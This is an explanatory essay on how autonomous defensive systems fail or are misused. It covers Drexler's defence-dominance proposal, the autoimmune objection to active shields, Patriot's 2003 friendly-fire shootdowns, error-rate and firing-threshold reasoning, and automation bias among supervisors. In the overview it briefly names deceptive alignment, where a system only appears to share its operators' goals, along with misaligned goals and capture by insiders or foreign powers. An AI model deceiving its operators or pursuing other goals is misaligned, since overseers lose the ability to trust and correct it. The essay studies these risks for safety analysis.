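# How autonomous defensive AI systems could fail, be seized or start wars

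## What autonomous defensive AI systems are and why they are proposed

Autonomous defensive infrastructure consists of large, permanent systems that detect attacks and respond to them with little or no human involvement in each decision. A missile shield, for example, tracks incoming warheads and fires interceptors at them. A cyber-defence agent with administrator rights, which give it full control of the machines it protects, monitors a network and disconnects computers that an intruder seems to have entered. A gene-synthesis screening system compares orders for custom-made DNA with the genomes of dangerous organisms and refuses any that match.

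Smaller systems of this kind have existed for decades, and in 2025 the United States announced Golden Dome, a missile shield for the whole country. Some writers on AI strategy want to go much further. The proposal with the most theory behind it comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his 1980s book on nanotechnology. Drexler thinks advanced AI could design and mass-produce defences on such a scale that rival great powers would each be safe from attack and would no longer need to dominate one another to feel secure. A system with the reach and speed to stop any attack could also do enormous damage if it acted against the wrong target or on the wrong person's orders.

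### The security dilemma

States that want only peace still arm against each other, because much of what one state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this problem, which is called the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such an option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade. Germany built a fleet of its own, and the British foreign secretary warned the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain.

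Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on protection to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states behave like aggressors, and Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. If defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart, peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, so a state that buys them reveals itself as an aggressor. Jervis called this world "doubly stable". He thought Europe could have had it before 1914 if French and German leaders had understood that the technology they already possessed could make both countries secure behind strong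 defences.

### Drexler's proposal

Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, proposes using AI to build the doubly stable world. His argument starts from what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, develop, deploy and adapt complex systems quickly and in quantity, which he expects AI to multiply. He calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that attack and defence appear on roughly the same scale, and he does not claim that any particular defensive technology beats its offensive counterpart. If two powers agree to build defences in huge numbers and to add no new offensive weapons, an interceptor that costs more than the missile it stops may still be good enough. Jervis's dollar test then matters much less, as long as each power can check that the other is keeping the agreement.

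For verification, Drexler relies on structured transparency, which reveals one agreed fact and hides the rest. A rival might confirm, for example, that a factory makes interceptors without learning how they work. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools for this, including automated redaction, filters on what an inspector may ask, and time windows for access. Drexler does not expect governments to change course soon, but he wants analysts to have plans ready for when the dangers of an AI arms race have become plain to everyone. He thinks the change in military forces might then take years or even months.

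*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) presents the choice facing two great powers as a table of payoffs. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

| | B cooperates on defence | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates on defence | +95 / +95 | −100 / +100 |
| A seeks domination | +100 / −100 | ±100? / ±100? |

The question marks are Drexler's own. Nobody can know who would win an AI arms race, so if both sides seek domination, both risk losing everything.

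Winning scores only five points more than cooperating because Drexler expects AI to enlarge the world's resources so much that the size of a state's share matters far less than it does now. He assumes that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling is worth as much as the last. If total resources grew a thousandfold, a state that holds half of them today would gain about 92 percent as much value by keeping its half as by ending up with nine tenths. Drexler concedes that this counts only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or the recovery of sacred territory, which matter a lot to some governments.

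Drexler's numbers are only illustrative. If the arms race is a bet that a state wins with probability *p*, its expected value is 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 100. At even odds that is zero, and it exceeds the 95 from mutual cooperation only if the state is more than 97.5 percent sure of winning. This is Drexler's point, and it is a strong one. But a state choosing on its own does better by seeking domination, whatever its rival does. If the rival cooperates, domination is worth 100 and cooperation 95. If the rival seeks domination, cooperation brings a certain loss of 100, and any chance of winning the race is better than that. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Drexler writes that informed, rational states would choose to cooperate if they had confidence in each other, and on his own figures this conclusion depends entirely on that condition.

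The defences have to supply that confidence, which they can do only by changing the payoffs. Jervis thought that the fear of exploitation, of cooperating while the other side cheats, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. If the defences work, a state that cooperates while the other cheats no longer loses 100, and the cheat no longer gains 100. Once the gain from cheating falls below 95, neither side profits by leaving the bargain. If the defences fail when they are needed, or a rival has found a way to switch them off, the cooperating state can lose 100 again.

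A shield can also help a state attack. Jervis saw this problem, but Drexler, who borrows his framework, does not address it in *Coercive Cooperation*. Nuclear powers deter each other because each can destroy the other's cities. A state that could protect its own cities could still threaten its rival's without facing the same threat, so Jervis classed city defences as offensive in a world of nuclear deterrence. Even ordinary air defences can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without the anti-aircraft missiles that covered the battlefield. Drexler's general answer is for both powers to deploy together, in verified steps. Whichever power first sees the need for this presses the other to join, mainly by warning of the dangers that the race itself creates. That may work, but it makes the middle of the transition the most dangerous time, because one side's shield could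 then be well ahead of the other's.

Drexler argues in a footnote that such defences could be strong enough, offering what he calls a simple truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." His example is an engineered pandemic. Even if nobody could stop one, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and step in before anyone made the organism. To be "properly positioned" for this, they would have to be inside every facility on Earth that makes DNA, with the power to overrule the people who work there. Drexler grants that intervention on this level suggests dystopia, but replies that dystopia has many other possible sources and that any realistic way of governing power will need advanced AI anyway. This does not solve the basic problem that a system that can thwart anything can also thwart harmless or lawful activities.

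### Active shields and the autoimmune objection

The idea goes back to Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler warned that dangerous molecule-sized machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do, could out-compete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. His remedy was the active shield, which Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, summarised as an immune system for the biosphere that would defend against dangerous replicators, whether they escaped from a laboratory or somebody made them out of malice.

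Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought the shield itself extremely dangerous. He wrote that nothing could prevent it from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". In an autoimmune disease, the body's defences mistake its own tissue for an invader. Joy made his claim in a single sentence and offered no proof, but the rest of his essay gives some reasons for it. After about twenty-five years of work on software and networks, he believed that engineers overestimate their design abilities, and that changes to a system with many interacting parts cascade in ways that are hard to predict.

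Joy also compared the active shield with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might let through only a few percent of the missiles but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Joy concluded that people should relinquish the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up biological weapons. An essay published by Nanotechnology Now (2004) also doubted active shields, calling them "seemingly suicidal". Instead of relinquishment, it proposed the "superswarm option" for discussion, but admitted that this too was insane in its own way.

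The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy twice. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) opposed relinquishment, arguing that a ban on whole fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. As evidence that defences can keep up with self-copying threats, he cited the computer virus, whose damage he put at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He addressed the autoimmune point only later, in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006). The human immune system does sometimes attack the body, he wrote, but nobody would choose to live without one, because a person without one would ordinarily die within weeks. He added that a technological immune system would develop even if nobody planned it, through piecemeal responses to each new threat, as antivirus software had.

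Kurzweil's reply does show that the possibility of an autoimmune failure is not, by itself, a reason to go undefended. One has to compare the harm the shield might do with the harm from the attacks it would stop. Joy did so only briefly, writing that the side effects of developing shields against robotics and genetic engineering would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves, and he gave no estimate of either harm. But Kurzweil's analogy is weak in one respect. Each person has a separate immune system, so when one goes wrong, only one person falls ill. A unified shield can be what engineers call a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone disables or misdirects the whole system, for everything behind it. The Foresight Institute, a technology organisation that Drexler founded, has argued for many separate shields for this sort of reason. The comparison with computer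 viruses is also weak, because antivirus software developed when mistakes were mostly a nuisance, and Kurzweil himself expected the stakes to be far higher once software controlled a planetary immune system.

Drexler has since dropped the most alarming part of the picture, the tiny machines that copy themselves. In the letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) wrote that such machines would be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that factories of desktop size or larger would do the job better. In his recent proposals, he accordingly describes mass-produced defensive systems and does not mention swarms that multiply in the wild. The autoimmune objection still applies, because it requires only that the defenders have the power to act widely and could misjudge what they see, whatever their size and whether or not they copy themselves.

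### Speed, human control and the wrong master

Designers of autonomous defensive systems keep taking people out of the decisions because an attack can leave little time to respond. Kurzweil's paper imagines hostile machines that spread thinly around the world, unnoticed, and then begin to multiply on a signal. If they doubled every 100 seconds, fifty doublings would increase their number about a thousand trillion times in roughly an hour and a half. Such machines may never exist, but missiles can cross an ocean in about half an hour, and attacks on computers can spread in seconds.

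A system with a human in the loop needs a person to approve each action, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. DNA screening can keep a human in the loop because an order can wait a day while a biologist looks at it. Defence against a salvo of missiles probably cannot, and whether a cyber-defence agent can depends on how fast the intruder moves. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps people in charge of choosing among plans, with AI systems to advise them, while specialised systems carry out limited tasks. Launching a single interceptor would presumably count as one of those tasks, so people could choose the overall plan and still leave thousands of separate actions to machines.

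This can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. It does no harm until a person or another machine acts on it. A false engagement is a defensive action against something harmless or friendly, such as when an interceptor hits an airliner or an agent disconnects a hospital.

A defensive system may also achieve its goals and still cause a disaster. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its operators intended. Drexler argues that safety need not rest on trusting any one AI, but he counts deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its operators' goals, and misuse by people as real risks. He regards these as problems of engineering and governance. The worst form of misuse is capture, which can happen even when the system has no technical fault. In capture, people who have no right to a defensive system take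 effective control of it, or people who do have that right use it for a forbidden purpose.

### The parts that can fail

An autonomous defence can fail in seven ways. First, it may misidentify a target, mistaking an airliner for a missile or an administrator working late for an intruder. Second, human supervisors may miss its mistakes, because they often have only seconds to catch them and little information beyond the system's own display. Third, its warnings may reach the people who command nuclear forces, so a false alarm could lead to retaliation and start a war. Fourth, when sites share software, one faulty update can reach all of them within an hour. Fifth, the system may have the wrong goal, so that the better it performs, the more harm it does. Sixth, a leader or an engineer with legitimate access may turn the defence on the people it protects. Seventh, a foreign power may get in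 through the suppliers, maintenance accounts and network connections that every large system needs.

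## How an accurate air defence comes to fire on friendly aircraft

The best-documented misidentifications by an automated defence come from Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries probably destroyed all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles they fired at. They also shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. Militaries call the mistaken destruction of their own or allied forces fratricide. Patriot's computers used programmed criteria rather than machine learning, but they could detect, classify and rank targets, and fire without waiting for a person.

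### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery consists mainly of a radar, up to eight launchers and a control truck, the only part with people in it during a battle. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early field manual, the radar's panel stays still and steers its beam electronically. When the beam finds an object, the computer in the truck follows it from one echo to the next and builds a track, a running record of its position, height, speed and direction.

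The computer then classifies the track by comparing its speed and path with stored criteria for different threats. A ballistic missile falls fast along a curve that the computer can use to work out its launch and impact points. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions to destroy the radar, so an object descending towards the battery may match the criteria for one.

The battery next uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange. It sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and crews sometimes have the wrong codes. The 1987 manual lists six possible identities, including "hostile", "assumed friend" and "unknown".

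The computer ranks the targets by priority. In semiautomatic mode, the operators then choose which of the processed targets to fire at. In automatic mode, the computer selects targets and fires while the operators watch and can override it. The missile flies towards a predicted meeting point. As it gets close, it picks up radar energy reflected off the target and relays its measurements to the ground, where the computer works out corrections. This makes Patriot very accurate, but the guidance works the same way whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile.

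A battery's crew can learn through data links that someone else has already identified the object on its screen. A battalion control centre directs up to six batteries, and *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter in a later Army manual, describes data links from the centre to neighbouring battalions and the Air Force.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to the Ali Al Salem air base. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

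The computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the jet met its criteria. These were very broad because they were based on the many models of such missiles available around the world. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery sent an encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, and received no reply. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had replied to any IFF signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded, which the board counted as a contributory factor. The codes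 would have made no difference, though, if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The battery had no data link to headquarters because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder if they had had a view of the wider airspace. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) concluded that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

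The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they believed the track was a missile heading for them. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that they had fired within their rules of engagement, according to the Defense Department's report *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

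### The F-16 and the F/A-18

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about thirty miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar. AP reported no American casualties. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* says the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and the radar had misidentified the jet as a foe. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes a pilot who complained that aircrews had no idea where the Patriots were, and who was plainly relieved that one fewer radar could now target them.

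The second shootdown came on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's findings. One battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion control centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The centre ordered two missiles fired, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

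In this case the batteries could share what they saw, and sharing made things worse. Central Command did not explain how three sets of operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. Ding cites one explanation from the physicist Theodore Postol, that the radars interfered with each other. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. If this happened near Karbala, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first, because the same fault produced both.

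In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had travelled with the battalion earlier in the war, adds details from unnamed Army sources. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery's own position. An operator could have called up the target's speed by pressing a tab, but the missiles left before anyone checked. About a hundred miles to the south, another battery had orders to fire on the second F/A-18, which had also started to appear on the screen as a missile. Its officers had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. Neither Riggs nor the Post reported what happened to the jets' IFF. Nobody can reconstruct the events with certainty, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

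False tracks were a familiar problem by then. Before the invasion, Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. Their screens were showing a Navy F/A-18 as a missile. An article on his reporting, *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), puts the number of false missile tracks before and during the invasion in the hundreds. A battery in Jordan had seen them as well, but units in different countries did not share what they had learned, according to the Army's own information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003).

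### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It counted eight of the nine engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable one, and no missile in those engagements caused damage or loss of life. This record covers only the missiles Patriot fired at. Central Command told Arms Control Today that crews had not fired at six others because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

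The board found three weaknesses behind the fratricides. The first was Mode 4 IFF, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. In November 2001 a senior military council had already directed the services to strengthen their Mode 4 procedures, and three months before the war the Air Land Sea Application Center published a manual on the subject, *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System* (2002).

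The links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were also far weaker than commanders tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not make. In thirty days, Patriot crews engaged nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, and software, displays and training that gave operators more control.

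*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. Ding gives three out of twelve, or 25 percent, but that includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

### Why a small error rate was not small enough

Patriot had an 18 percent fratricide rate in Iraq even though it shot down only two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. The two figures differ so much because the base rate, the share of all the objects a system sees that are real attacks, was very low. There were more than 4,500 friendly sorties for every missile that Patriot engaged.

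Suppose an air defence wrongly fires on one friendly sortie in 10,000 and fires on every enemy attack. Over 41,000 friendly sorties, it will make about 4.1 false engagements. If there are also nine real attacks, nearly a third of its 13.1 engagements will be against friendly aircraft. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, and for a war with a hundred times as many attacks.

| Error rate per friendly sortie | Expected false engagements | Share of engagements, 9 attacks | Share of engagements, 900 attacks |
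|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4.4% | 0.05% |

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the Army could have reported a fratricide rate of 0.2 percent, but the same number of friendly aircraft would have been lost and the same three airmen would have died. The percentage helps an operator judge how far to trust an alarm, but the error rate per flight matters more to a pilot.

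That rate is uncertain. Not every sortie crossed a Patriot's field of view, and if only a quarter did, the rate among those that did was about one in 5,000. But a single flight could pass several batteries and give each of them many chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, which would make the error rate per observation tiny. Two events are also a very small sample. By the usual statistical standard, they are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about an eighth of the observed one to more than three times as high.

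### When a defence should fire

A defence cannot avoid these errors simply by demanding certainty, because it would then let real missiles through. Decision theory gives a rule for balancing the two dangers. Let the evidence ratio be the number of times more likely a hostile object is than a friendly one to produce what the sensors show. The defence should fire only when

evidence ratio > (cost of a false engagement × number of friends) / (cost of a miss × number of enemies).

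Before the sensors report anything, the odds that an object is hostile are the number of enemies divided by the number of friends. The sensor evidence multiplies those odds by the evidence ratio. Firing is worthwhile if the updated odds, multiplied by the harm from failing to fire on an enemy, exceed the harm from firing on a friend. Rearranging this inequality gives the rule.

With 41,000 friends and nine enemies, the evidence ratio has to exceed about 4,600 to justify firing, if shooting a friend is as bad as letting an enemy through. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that nearly every anti-radiation missile matches the computer's criteria and that one friendly jet in fifty does too. A match then has an evidence ratio of 50. If missiles never answer IFF and one friendly aircraft in a hundred fails to answer, silence has a ratio of 100. The product is 5,000, which is just enough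 to fire. But if IFF fails on one friendly aircraft in ten, the ratio for silence falls to 10 and the product to 500, so the crew should hold fire. Frequent IFF failures on friendly aircraft therefore make silence weak evidence of a missile, even when the battery's own equipment is working.

The effects of two pieces of evidence on the odds can be multiplied only if the evidence is independent. Two independent radar reports that each multiply the odds by 100 would together multiply them by 10,000. If interference between the radars causes both reports, the second adds almost nothing. The operators near Karbala could not tell from their screens which was the case.

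The harm from each kind of error matters just as much. If letting a missile through is ten times as bad as shooting down a jet, the threshold drops from about 4,600 to about 460, and the evidence worth 500 is enough to justify firing. Commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads, so they had reason to treat letting a missile through as especially bad. For the Tornado, however, the relevant threat was anti-radiation missiles, and the board's public summary mentions no Iraqi attack with one. With so few expected, the threshold should have been far higher than for ballistic missiles.

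The threshold should fall when attacks are frequent. With 900 incoming missiles and the two errors equally bad, it would be about 46, so silence, which counts for 100, would be enough to justify firing. Firing on silence alone would be dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft, so commanders who expect a heavy attack need to keep their own aircraft away from the batteries. The safe corridors that the board recommended reduce the number of friendly aircraft where a battery is free to fire. The threshold has to rise again when the attack ends. In 2003 the Army prepared for heavy attacks and mostly kept the threshold low when they did not come. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement, even after repeated false tracks.

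One crew did change its own threshold for firing. The day after White's death, the same battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the crew had lost contact with the control centre. They had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which would probably have saved the Tornado. Waiting is dangerous if the missile is real and aimed at the crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, by the journalist Kelsey Atherton, reports a proposal from the analyst Larry Lewis to let machines take more of this risk. A battery with no people near it can wait, because losing it costs only money. This works only when the battery is defending itself rather than a city.

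### Why known faults stayed in the software

The Army could have adjusted Patriot's criteria for Iraq before the war. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying targets, but neither the software upgrades nor the operators' training fully dealt with the problem. According to the Army's 2003 information paper, crews knew very little about the settings they loaded at start-up or how those settings affected the air battle.

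Ding blames the way armed forces buy software. Under the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements first, contractors design and build to them, and the soldiers who will use the system try it only near the end. Ding argues that this causes accidents because displays suit the specification better than the user, developers miss hazards that an experienced operator would have seen, and changing the basic design costs too much by the time testing reveals a hazard. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who wrote the 2007 report, told Ding about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

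Ding finds a similar history behind the worst case of this kind, in which the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft would. Years earlier, Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had pressed the contractor to display how fast a target was climbing or descending. The contractor did not, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads.

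Two older theories compete with Ding's. According to the first, accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts interact quickly. According to the second, well-trained organisations with a strong safety culture can prevent them. Ding concedes that the false tracks near Karbala fit the first theory fairly well, since developers could hardly have predicted them. But testing had revealed the risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, so that failure was foreseeable, and a more careful crew could not have fixed it.

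This explains well why the fault survived, but it explains less well why the Tornado's transponder lost power or why the battery's radios were still in transit. Ding's positive example is also rather far from air defence, because it involves a flight-planning tool that did not fire missiles and that nobody was trying to deceive. The tool became overloaded during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, and an Air Force software team repaired it within twelve hours with help from its users.

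*Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (U.S. Army, 2004) lists changes the Army made after 2003, including satellite radios for battalion control centres and software that classifies objects better. Brookings reports that Army doctrine later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the computer recognises it as one. In 2003 the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so the rule would not have applied to either.

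### Whether better AI solves the problem

A better classifier would help a great deal. It could combine radar with infrared images, flight plans and reports from other sensors within the minute that the Tornado's crew had. Near Karbala, more automation might have saved White, because software could have checked the target's speed before launch faster than any operator could press a tab.

Patriot's developers had the same hope. Hawley records that they kept looking for technical fixes for misclassification, including greater use of artificial intelligence, but that the system as a whole remained unreliable. AI in 2026 is far better than anything they had, so their failure is weak evidence about what is possible now, though it is stronger evidence that testing can miss problems that appear in the field. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen the false tracks before they reached Kuwait,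 and Raytheon's training system could not reproduce them for practice. A machine-learning classifier would have had no examples of them to learn from either. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that a real battlefield will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and test a system.

An enemy will also try to cause mistakes. A cruise missile can follow an airliner's route, which weakens the evidence that it is hostile. Cheap decoys can make an attack look larger than it is and push defenders to lower their threshold for firing while their own aircraft are in the air. A false warning, like the one Soviet officers received in 1983, could also push them to lower it, without any enemy action. The right threshold is highest when nobody expects an attack, which gives an enemy a strong reason to attack then.

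Scale is the hardest problem for the very large defences that Drexler proposes. At Patriot's rate of two errors in 41,000 sorties, a permanent national shield that watched 30 million flights a year would fire on almost 1,500 harmless aircraft annually. A classifier a thousand times better, with an error rate of about one in 20 million, would still hit one or two, and in a year of peace every engagement would be false. Testing could hardly prove that the classifier was that good. If it made no errors in a run of trials, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that its error rate was below about three divided by the number of trials. To establish a rate of one in 20 million, they would need some 60 million realistic trials without a mistake.

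Adding batteries can also make identification less reliable. Government Executive reported that in exercises before the war, so many systems sent IFF queries that aircraft transponders became overloaded and stopped replying properly. A larger network might therefore leave more friendly aircraft unable to reply unless its designers limited which systems could send queries.

A defence can tolerate a much higher share of false engagements when each one does little harm and can be reversed. Suppose a cyber-defence agent checks a million logins a day, wrongly blocks one in 100,000, and catches one real intruder a week. It will block seventy legitimate users for every intruder, so almost 99 percent of its blocks will be mistakes. If each mistake delays someone by five minutes and an intrusion could cost millions, blocking is still the right choice under the firing rule. The same error rate would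 be intolerable if the agent shut down hospital equipment, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Modern warships still fire on friendly aircraft by mistake. Janes reported that the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea in December 2024.

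## What human supervisors of automated defences can and cannot catch

The captain of the *Gettysburg* himself decided to fire on the F/A-18. Armed forces often promise that a person will approve, or at least watch, what an automated weapon does. That person is much less likely to catch the machine's mistakes if they are bored, out of practice or looking at a screen that repeats those mistakes.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to supervise

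In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then the US Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked about the Patriot crews who had fought in Iraq, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recalls that the accidental shootdowns had not surprised him, because he had thought such accidents likely ever since the Army began to run Patriot in automatic mode.

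Supervising an automated defence can be boring, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Staying alert for hours while nothing unusual happens is hard and stressful, and Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect this of anyone. Automation gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more to monitor, because a more complex system has more components and so more status readings. After the system has made a long run of correct decisions, operators start to believe it is always right and skip checks they would once have made.

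This problem gets worse as the system becomes more accurate, because operators see fewer of its mistakes. The imagined national shield would attack only about three harmless aircraft every two years. If a hundred control rooms shared the work equally, each would face such a mistake about once in 67 years, and most operators would retire without having seen one.

Operators who only watch an automated system also lose the knowledge they need to step in. They notice abnormal events later than someone who has been running the system by hand, and they act more slowly because they first have to work out what is going on. Their basic skills also fade over the years, which is already a serious problem among pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls. Simulators only partly help, because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs its skill are the hardest to train for.

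Even an alert and practised crew has little information to act on in the last minute. Hawley judges ballistic-missile engagements too complex and too fast for people to take part in directly, so a crew can at most stop one. The crew bases that decision on a display produced by the computer running the engagement. If that computer has mislabelled a jet as a missile, the display shows a missile and may give no sign of the error.

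### Experiments on automation bias

*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls unwarranted over-reliance on automation "automation bias". People with this bias miss things the machine does not flag and accept its output without question.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a laboratory experiment in which people did a simulated flying task. Some of them had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. People without the computer did better at the monitoring task. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted it. Correct information on a console therefore does not help much if the operator has stopped looking at it.

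In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military task, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected the result.

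This suggests that a short introductory course might leave operators most prone to over-trusting the system, because they would know enough to trust it but not enough to question it. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake and no long shifts. The study is better evidence about which people over-trust AI than about how often a trained crew would do so in combat.

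### How the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the machine

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once a person gave Safeguard the go-ahead, the computer ran the battle. That was reasonable for the opening minutes of a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error was worth taking. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to confuse. Hawley's early studies suggested that the logic handled ambiguous situations too poorly for use against ordinary air threats. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

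In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley heard several stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on what research into automation implied for air defence. He urged caution to the people developing the system and its training, but did not persuade them. Twelve years later, a senior member of the Army's team investigating the Iraq shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

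This is Hawley's own account, and it reflects well on him. But the Defense Science Board, which had no stake in his 1992 paper, also wanted operators to have more control and better training.

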